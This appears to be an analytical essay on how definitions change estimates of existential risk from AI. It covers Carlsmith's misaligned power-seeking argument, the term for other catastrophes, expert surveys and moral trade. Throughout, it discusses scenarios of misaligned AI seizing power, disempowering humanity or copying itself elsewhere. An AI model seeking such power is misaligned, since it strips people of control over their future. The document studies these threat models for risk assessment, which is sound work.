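Great wealth could also help. People soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, so even weak altruism might eventually guide most of their spending. But so far billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. The very rich may also find new selfish uses for their wealth, such as making thousands of happy copies of themselves.

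In Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument, objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so alien that people who learn them have no wish to act on them. If there are none, nothing outside people's own preferences would lead them towards the same answer. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

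This argument gives strong reason to doubt that nearly everyone will agree on one exact ideal, but weaker reason to doubt partial agreement, which could still make the future much better. MacAskill's estimates have changed because of arguments like these. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. With S at 80%, raising F from 1% to 10% reduces the model's ratio from about 400 to 36.

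### Trade between different values

People might not need to agree if they could trade. Suppose most people want something like common-sense utopia, and a small minority are total utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of bargain is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

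Trade between groups works best when they want different resources. If two groups both have linear values and disagree about the best use of a galaxy, neither can give one up without a loss. They might find a compromise, such as minds that are both very happy and very wise, but it may be far from the best by either standard. Two religions that each want everyone to worship their own god would find it even harder to compromise.

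The outcome then depends on how many resources people with the right values start with. As a rough guess, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists would make up only about a tenth of the people with linear preferences of some kind. The altruists would still disagree with one another.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a more promising kind of trade. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. They also value flourishing civilisations, but a galaxy of those is worth only a thousandth as much to them. Acting alone, they would all choose the simulations. If they all agreed to create civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, which is 1,000 times better for everyone.

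Each person would do even better by simulating themselves while everyone else kept the agreement. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. The agreement also requires power to be spread widely. If only 100 people owned the galaxies, it would give each of them 100 galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them as simulations of themselves, so they would be better off refusing it. A small group that seized power would therefore have much less reason to spend its resources on what everyone values.

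Even with enough people and good institutions, the trade might fail. Some people may spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good, whatever it costs, as many people seem to do now. The things everybody values a little might also turn out to be worthless.

Threats to create suffering, described earlier, are another danger. On views that give bad lives much more weight than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value gained from trade. A majority could also vote to ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more optimistic about trade than about moral agreement, but they do not think either is likely to lead to a mostly-great future.

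### Whether anyone can improve flourishing

A large problem is not a priority if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill calls this the strongest objection to his view, which is why he claims only that work on flourishing has roughly the same priority as work on survival.

If the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the expected share of achievable value realised given survival (F) is 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value. Raising F from 10% to 10.125% adds the same amount. The increase in F is smaller, but nobody can measure F or check afterwards whether a policy changed it.

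MacAskill and Trammell give several reasons for pessimism. Rules about digital minds or the ownership of space may need international agreement, whereas a single company or government can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. Some of the most important decisions will come after AI has transformed the economy, so early work could be irrelevant. People living now might also oppose changes that go against their interests.

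The main reason given for optimism is that AI safety once looked hopeless too. A decade earlier, there was almost nowhere to work on it, but early research and new organisations made it a practical field. The comparison is limited because it relies on one example, chosen after it had succeeded, and because a growing field has not necessarily solved its problem. Still, some present decisions about flourishing are fairly concrete, such as what values to give AI systems and who may mine asteroids.

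MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel out. They also think the problem is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, the three guesses would make flourishing about 100 times more important to work on. But they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which suggests that they do not trust the guesses much.

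### Whether later generations could correct mistakes

A civilisation that is only 10% as good as it could be might improve over the next million years. If such civilisations usually improved, the value of the future given survival would be much higher than 10% of what is achievable, and present mistakes would matter much less. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as an early division of outer space, would limit improvement. Contentment would too, because people who could design their descendants' preferences might make them perfectly happy with a mediocre world, and then nobody would press for change.

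Williams recommended making research into moral mistakes an urgent priority and keeping society flexible enough to act quickly on the findings. MacAskill develops a similar idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill contrasts it with designing an ideal society in advance, which has gone badly in the past, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. A society can prepare for a future it can't yet describe, just as teenagers who don't know what they want to do can still benefit from a good education.

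His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. Society should also keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win. It should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

These aims can conflict. Arrangements that are hard to overturn are a kind of lock-in, and a society that keeps every option open also keeps the bad ones. People would want many items on the list even if they were only fixing urgent problems, so the idea is most useful when the two approaches lead to different choices. One such case is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to allow more time for wise decisions. MacAskill raises this question, but the concept alone is not enough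 to answer it.

If near-best futures are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, attempts to reach one will probably fail. It might then be wiser to aim for a very good future that is easier to reach and maintain. A future worth a thousandth as much as the best feasible one could still be far better than any society that has ever existed. The same policies will often serve both aims, since a concentration of power threatens both. The aims conflict when a plan offers a small chance of an extraordinary future but makes a good one less likely, as some attempts to give all power to one wise ruler would.

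## How the definition changes the probability

Nobody can judge such a trade without some idea of how likely the different bad futures are. With *D* again standing for disempowerment by misaligned AI and *C* for an existential catastrophe, the full chance of a catastrophe is

P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D).

The first product is Carlsmith's 5.1%, with P(D) at 5.4%. The second depends on *r*, the share of the other 94.6% of futures that are existential catastrophes for some other reason. Carlsmith did not estimate *r*.

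### Filling in the missing term

The total rises from 5.1% to 6.1% if *r* is 1%, to 9.9% if *r* is 5%, and to 14.6% if *r* is 10%. It doubles when *r* reaches 5.4%. These values of *r* are illustrations, not estimates, and so is the first term, which Carlsmith has revised. The table repeats the sum for his low and high guesses and for 10%, which is close to his 2022 revision, with premise 6 kept at 95% throughout.

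| Catastrophe through misaligned AI | Total if r = 1% | Total if r = 5% | Total if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (low guesses) | 2.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 5.1% (2021 estimate) | 6.1% | 9.9% | 14.6% |
| 10% (near the 2022 revision) | 10.9% | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| 40% (high guesses) | 40.6% | 42.9% | 45.8% |

The missing term matters most for people who think an AI takeover is unlikely. If *r* is 5%, the term multiplies the lowest estimate by six but raises the highest by only about 7%. Someone who rejects the case for misaligned power-seeking therefore has more reason to consider other bad outcomes than someone who accepts it.

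Changing the definition of catastrophe can move *r* far outside this range. Suppose a future counts as catastrophic if it is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one, and 90% of futures without an AI takeover fall below that line. Then *r* and the total are both 90%, even though predictions about what will happen haven't changed. If only extinction counts, *r* might be 1% or less. P(C | D) would fall too, since AI systems that took power might leave people alive.

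"Not *D*" also includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that have nothing to do with AI. Because the premises stop at 2070, it includes an AI takeover in 2080 too. A total for AI alone, or for this century alone, has to leave out some of these outcomes.

The table splits "not *D*" by which of Carlsmith's premises fails first. The probabilities in the second column follow from his credences, and the values of *r* are again invented.

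| First premise to fail | Probability | Illustrative r | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No APS systems by 2070 | 35.0% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 2. Weak incentives to build them | 13.0% | 5% | 0.7 points |
| 3. Practical PS-alignment is not so much harder | 31.2% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| 4. No high-impact misaligned power-seeking | 7.3% | 10% | 0.7 points |
| 5. Power-seeking stops short of disempowerment | 8.1% | 10% | 0.8 points |

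These figures add about 5.7 percentage points, for a total of 10.8%. More than half of the increase comes from futures in which alignment turns out to be manageable, because a ruler who wants obedient AI systems needs alignment to work.

The split also shows what happens if Thorstad is right that the argument for premise 3 is weak. Cutting that premise's probability from 40% to 20% halves the first term, from 5.1% to 2.6%. But most of the lost probability moves into the third row, and the total falls only from 10.8% to 8.5%.

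### Measuring lost value instead

A probability of catastrophe counts every catastrophe as equally bad and every other future as no loss at all. Expected shortfall avoids this by measuring the average distance between the future and the best feasible one. Let the best feasible future be worth 1. Suppose that disempowerment by misaligned AI loses everything, and that all other futures average 0.1, in line with MacAskill's rough figure for futures that get through this century. The expected shortfall is then

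0.054 × 1 + 0.946 × 0.9 ≈ 0.054 + 0.851 = 0.905.

Disempowerment accounts for 0.054 of this shortfall, or about 6%. That share depends heavily on the assumption that the other futures average 0.1. If they averaged 0.5, disempowerment would account for 10% of the shortfall, and if they averaged 0.99, it would account for 85%.

The shortfall, unlike a probability, also depends on how bad a takeover is. If one takeover in ten led to a future worth −10 instead of 0, the average loss from a takeover would double, and takeover's share of the shortfall would rise to about 11%.

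A shortfall measures missing value, not danger. A world in which nothing ever went wrong, but which settled at a value of 0.1, would have a shortfall of 0.9. The split also doesn't show where effort would do the most good. Preventing every AI takeover would gain only 0.0054, not the full 0.054, because the rescued futures would presumably average 0.1 like the rest. Raising the average of the other futures from 0.1 to 0.106 would gain about as much.

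### Two people who separated the causes

Published estimates of "AI risk" often differ because people were answering different questions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in April 2023 by answering several of them. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 were for takeover by the smarter systems that those systems might build later. But he gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

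The 46% consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for everything else. His examples of the last group included a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and humanity driving itself crazy. Takeover was slightly less than half of the total. The other 24 points were irreversibly damaged futures without a takeover. He gave a 78% chance of no takeover, so his implied *r* is 24/78, or about 31%. Combined with Carlsmith's credences, that rate would give a total of 34%. This total is unreliable because the two men used different time limits, but a well-informed person can evidently choose an *r* far above 10%.

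Christiano suggested treating the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. One reader objected to sorting all futures into good and irreversibly damaged ones, because a future in which a tyrant ruled for a thousand years before humanity recovered would be neither. Someone else, whose takeover figures were similar to Christiano's, gave the other causes less weight because they thought the world was robust and hard to derail by accident.

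Estimates like these change meaning as people repeat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists Christiano's 46% among estimates of extinction risk, although his figure for most humans dying was 20%. The review warns that people use "doom" for extinction, for permanent disempowerment and for existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although his figure was for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent dystopias. The paper compares it with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, where users put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points. The two figures differ partly because they count different outcomes.

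A more recent example is a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer multiplied probabilities for his own chain of premises: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that further research fails too, 40% that no near miss persuades people to shut them down, and 80% that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. He gave about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through people misusing it. He expected most lost value to come from futures that avoid these outcomes but are still much worse than they could be. Counting only misaligned AI would make him look like an optimist, although he does not describe the situation that way.

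### What the surveys asked

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). The first question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second asked about the same outcome, but caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

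The outcome in these questions is much wider than premise 5, since a future can lose most of its value without anyone losing power. The cause in the second question is still narrow, and excludes a tyrant whose AI systems did exactly as they were told. One respondent noticed this and gave 56% on a loose reading of the question but 38% on the literal one, because the future might benefit if AI systems ignored what some of their owners wanted. Another was unsure whether "drastically less" covered a future that was great but could have been far better, and answered 20% as a compromise. A third answered 50% but would have said about 15% on the narrowest plausible reading. These are single respondents, but the first one's answer changed by 18 points with the reading and the third one's by 35, while the medians of the two questions differed by only 10.

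Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about causes more directly. They surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies from 135 people. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI:

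- A single hostile system quickly gains the ability to dominate the world.
- Many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail together, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.

The fourth was a war between humans that AI made worse, and the fifth was deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

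The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined 50%. If that share were right and those scenarios matched Carlsmith's premises, his 5.1% would imply a total probability of about 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. But the match is loose, because losing "some" influence is less than premise 5 requires, and the condition also covered catastrophes that people could have avoided by using *more* AI.

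The average answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the one in six that someone with no opinion might give to each of six options. Yet 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, which suggests that some did have opinions. They disagreed about which scenarios were unlikely, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is better evidence that experts saw many routes to catastrophe than that misaligned AI made up half of the risk.

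The largest survey is of AI researchers in general, 2,778 of whom answered questions from the research group AI Impacts in late 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Different respondents saw different versions of the main question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the wording, those who saw the general version estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

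A second version of the question named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median answer was 10%. A third kept the general wording but set a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The share of respondents who gave more than 10% was 47% for the general version, 51% for the loss-of-control version and 41% for the version with the time limit.

The loss-of-control result is odd because failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves. But naming a vivid mechanism seems to have raised the answers more than narrowing the event lowered them. If so, a survey that described a permanent AI-backed tyranny in similar detail might also get a higher figure than one that covered it only as part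 of a general question.

Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but they did not ask how likely such control was to become permanent. It is also unclear whether a human dictatorship counts as disempowerment "of the human species", for the reasons given earlier.

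A separate question was about the long-run effect of AI that could outperform people at every task. The median probability of an "extremely bad" effect was again 5%. Grace and colleagues suggest, based on this match, that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. They may be right, but human extinction was the only example in the question, and it may have influenced what respondents imagined.

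The general wording is still in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it word for word in a question to 241 AI models in November 2026. The models were trained on a great deal of what people say about AI risk, so their answers are poor evidence about the risk itself. People who use the wording still disagree about what it means. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One did not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were left. Another thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but not necessarily bad.

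### A disagreement that shrinks

The clearest evidence that definitions matter comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers counted only two outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million.

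At the end, the median probability was 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, a ratio of more than 160. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years and a longer list of outcomes, which added misaligned AI halving the human population and average human wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. On this broader question, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

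The time limit and the list changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The time limit was probably important, because the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Still, the two groups, which had seemed far apart, expected broadly similar trouble.

Neither list adequately covers the outcomes that the six premises omit. A permanent world dictatorship with eight billion subjects and a large economy is not an existential catastrophe under the first definition. Under the second, it is one only if the subjects are miserable enough. Suffering digital minds do not count under either definition, because the wellbeing in question is human. Nor does a contented civilisation that fails to achieve most of what it could have.

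Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in a comment on the study's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He roughly agreed with the worried group's probabilities but found the focus on extinction confusing, because he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. He also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that really represented their interests.

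In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used deaths as its measure. It asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. On a separate question, experts gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

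Asking about deaths and dictatorship separately was sensible, but neither answer is an estimate of existential risk. Humanity could recover from losing 10% of its people, as it has from plagues, and a country that turns authoritarian can turn back. A permanent tyranny might also begin without mass killing.

The table shows how little the main estimates have in common.

| Estimate | Cause | Outcome | Time limit | Result |
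|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Misaligned power-seeking | Disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | The takeover itself | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Any | Irreversibly damaged future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Bensinger, second question | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Value drastically reduced | None | 30% |
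| Grace and colleagues, general question | Any AI advance | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, narrow | AI | Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, broad | AI | Extinction, halved population or very low wellbeing | 1,000 years | 30% and 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI | Over 10% of people dead within five years | 2100 | 2% or 10% |

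None of the surveys gives a value for *r*. Estimating it would require asking people how likely the future is to go irreversibly wrong, assuming that misaligned AI never takes power.

### Keeping the argument narrow

One response is to keep the six premises unchanged and describe the result accurately, as the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking before 2070. One advantage of this narrow scope is that each premise describes a step in one mechanism, so critics can say which step they reject, as Thorstad does. Another is that the first five premises are almost purely descriptive.

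Moral disagreement still affects the estimate through the sixth premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, called 95% much too high in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He expected people to fight hard against AI systems with terrible goals, and usually to win. The systems that did take over would therefore tend to be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximised economic output and neglected opera. He also thought that AI might well end up with better values than humans have, since evolution is a crude process and still produced beings with a sophisticated morality. For that second reason alone, he would put the probability of catastrophe at half the probability of disempowerment. With Carlsmith's other credences, this gives a 2.7% probability of catastrophe.

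Carlsmith replied that in most of these futures people would badly want to stop the takeover and be unable to. He also didn't expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to arrive at anything like human morality. But he granted that someone pessimistic enough about where humanity is heading would see less at stake in losing control to AI.

That concession affects the second term. Aschenbrenner feared that humanity might stay "sedentary and decadent and stuck on this planet". Someone who believes this and counts such a future as a catastrophe should both lower P(C | D) and raise *r*. With P(C | D) at 50% and *r* at 10%, the narrow estimate almost halves, but the total rises from 5.1% to 12.2%. Reporting only the narrow estimate would wrongly suggest that this person had become more optimistic.

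The other weakness of a narrow estimate is that people may quote it without saying what it covers. Carlsmith was careful to define his number, but many people who quote a "p(doom)" are less careful, as the way they have quoted Christiano's 46% shows.

### Widening the final premise

A second response is to make premise 6 cover more outcomes, but this alone would barely raise the total, which would be only 5.4% even if premise 6 were given 100%. A wider argument would have to loosen the earlier premises too. For example, "misaligned AI systems permanently disempower humanity" might become "advances in AI permanently ruin the future". The new argument would cover nearly every bad long-term outcome of AI, but Carlsmith's reasons about objectives, training and power would no longer support most of it.

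Wide questions are still useful in surveys, because respondents can include routes that the organisers did not think of. But wide questions are vague. Even after Bensinger added explanatory notes and had several experts comment on his phrasing, respondents disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. A wide question also needs a rule for deciding when AI caused the loss. If a dictator would have seized power anyway and AI only made the regime last, it is hard to say whether AI was the cause.

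*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* gives a further reason against widening the definition. It points out that if a happy civilisation that never leaves Earth counts as an existential catastrophe, then so does everyone adopting an ethical theory that places no value on creating more people. That would build one side of an unresolved moral dispute into the definition. The essay recommends asking separately how long civilisation will last and how good life in it will be, whereas a wide premise combines both answers into one number, from which neither can be recovered.

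### A separate argument for each outcome

The third response is to give each outcome its own premise chain. The case about lock-in under human control already has four premises. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI could make an institution or a set of values last for an extremely long time, a 20% chance that some people then gain the power to use it this way, a 50% chance that they do, and a 70% chance that the result is very bad. The product is 4.2%. These inputs are invented, but someone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. Evidence about the security of military AI, for example, would affect only one premise.

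Adding the products can count the same outcome twice, because the arguments overlap. If the argument about AI takeover gives 5.1%, the one about human lock-in 4.2% and a third about vast suffering 2%, the sum is 11.3%. But much of the suffering would happen under a tyrant or under misaligned AI. If three-quarters of it did, the suffering argument would add only 0.5 points, and the total would be 9.8%. A coup that ends with the AI systems turning on the plotter should also be counted only once, under either takeover or lock-in.

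To deal with this problem, Christiano counted only the *additional* probability from each further cause. In their survey, Clarke and colleagues excluded cases from some scenarios if another scenario covered them, though they admitted that overlaps remained. A more systematic method is to sort every future by both who ends up in control and how good the result is, so that each falls in exactly one cell. In the table, all the percentages are invented except the first row's total, which is Carlsmith's P(D). "Mostly great" means worth at least half of the best feasible future.

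| In control in the long run | Worse than extinction | Nearly worthless | Mediocre | Mostly great | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| A few humans | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Humans more broadly | 0.4% | 1.6% | 70.6% | 10.0% | 82.6% |
| Nobody (extinction by other means, or drift) | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| **Total** | **1.6%** | **11.0%** | **76.8%** | **10.6%** | **100%** |

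Readers can now apply any definition without making a new forecast. The probability of catastrophe through misaligned AI is 5.1%, the sum of the first two cells in the top row. The probability of catastrophe from any cause is 12.6%, the sum of the first two columns. If the definition includes every future worth less than half as much as the best feasible one, the probability is 89.4%.

The rows also show different probabilities of disempowerment for different definitions. The probability is 5.4% if only misaligned AI counts, and 9.4% if disempowerment means that humans as a group no longer direct the future. It is 17.4% if disempowerment means that nearly every individual has lost power, since rule by dictators then counts too.

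People who disagree about ethics can often agree on each row's total and disagree only about how to divide it among the columns. Aschenbrenner would move about half of the top row to the right. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness might move a large part of the third row into the first column, and would then care more about that row than any other.

This method has drawbacks. Using sixteen cells suggests more precision than anybody has, and the borders between them are still vague. Describing more scenarios may also inflate the total probability, since people hesitate to give any described scenario a probability near zero. Carlsmith worried about the opposite bias, in which adding premises to one chain lowers the product.

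Even so, separate arguments seem the best of the three. They keep what is good about the narrow version, because Carlsmith's chain stays unchanged as one row, and people have to state what they could leave vague in a wide estimate. Wide surveys can then serve as a check. If someone's cells add up to 12.6% but they answer 40% when asked about AI ruining the future, they have left something out or understood the question differently.

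### When one risk falls and another rises

The choice matters most for decisions that affect several rows at once. Suppose a government merges all the leading AI projects into one. Without rivals, the developers can be more careful, and the risk of catastrophe through misaligned AI falls from 5.1% to 3.1%. But one organisation now controls all the most capable systems, which makes a coup easier. If *r* rises from 5% to 8% as a result, the total goes from 9.9% to 10.8%. The merger therefore removes about two-fifths of the risk under the narrow measure but slightly increases the risk under the wider one.

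More obedient AI would lower the first term but also be more useful to a tyrant, so technical work can face the same conflict. Some measures could help with both problems. Checking systems for hidden loyalties could reveal both a plotter's instructions and unintended goals, and good security makes it harder for anyone to steal a model or for a model to copy itself elsewhere. MacAskill, who puts the existential risk from AI takeover between 1% and 40%, says that the best strategies against it would ideally not worsen other risks, such as human coups. Many people in the field seem to think that those other risks get too little attention. At the February 2026 summit, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, while opinion leaned slightly against spending more on misaligned AI. The organisers had invited people who already worried about existential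 risk, and some of the talks and recommended reading argued for this shift, so the result is weak evidence of wider expert opinion.

Nobody knows *r*, but judging a plan like the merger does not require knowing it. If *r* starts at 5%, the merger stops being worthwhile once it pushes *r* above 7%. If *r* starts at 1%, the limit is about 3%, and if it starts at 10%, about 12%. In each case, the limit is roughly two percentage points above the starting value, so people who strongly disagree about how dangerous the world is could still agree on whether a single AI project would add more than that.
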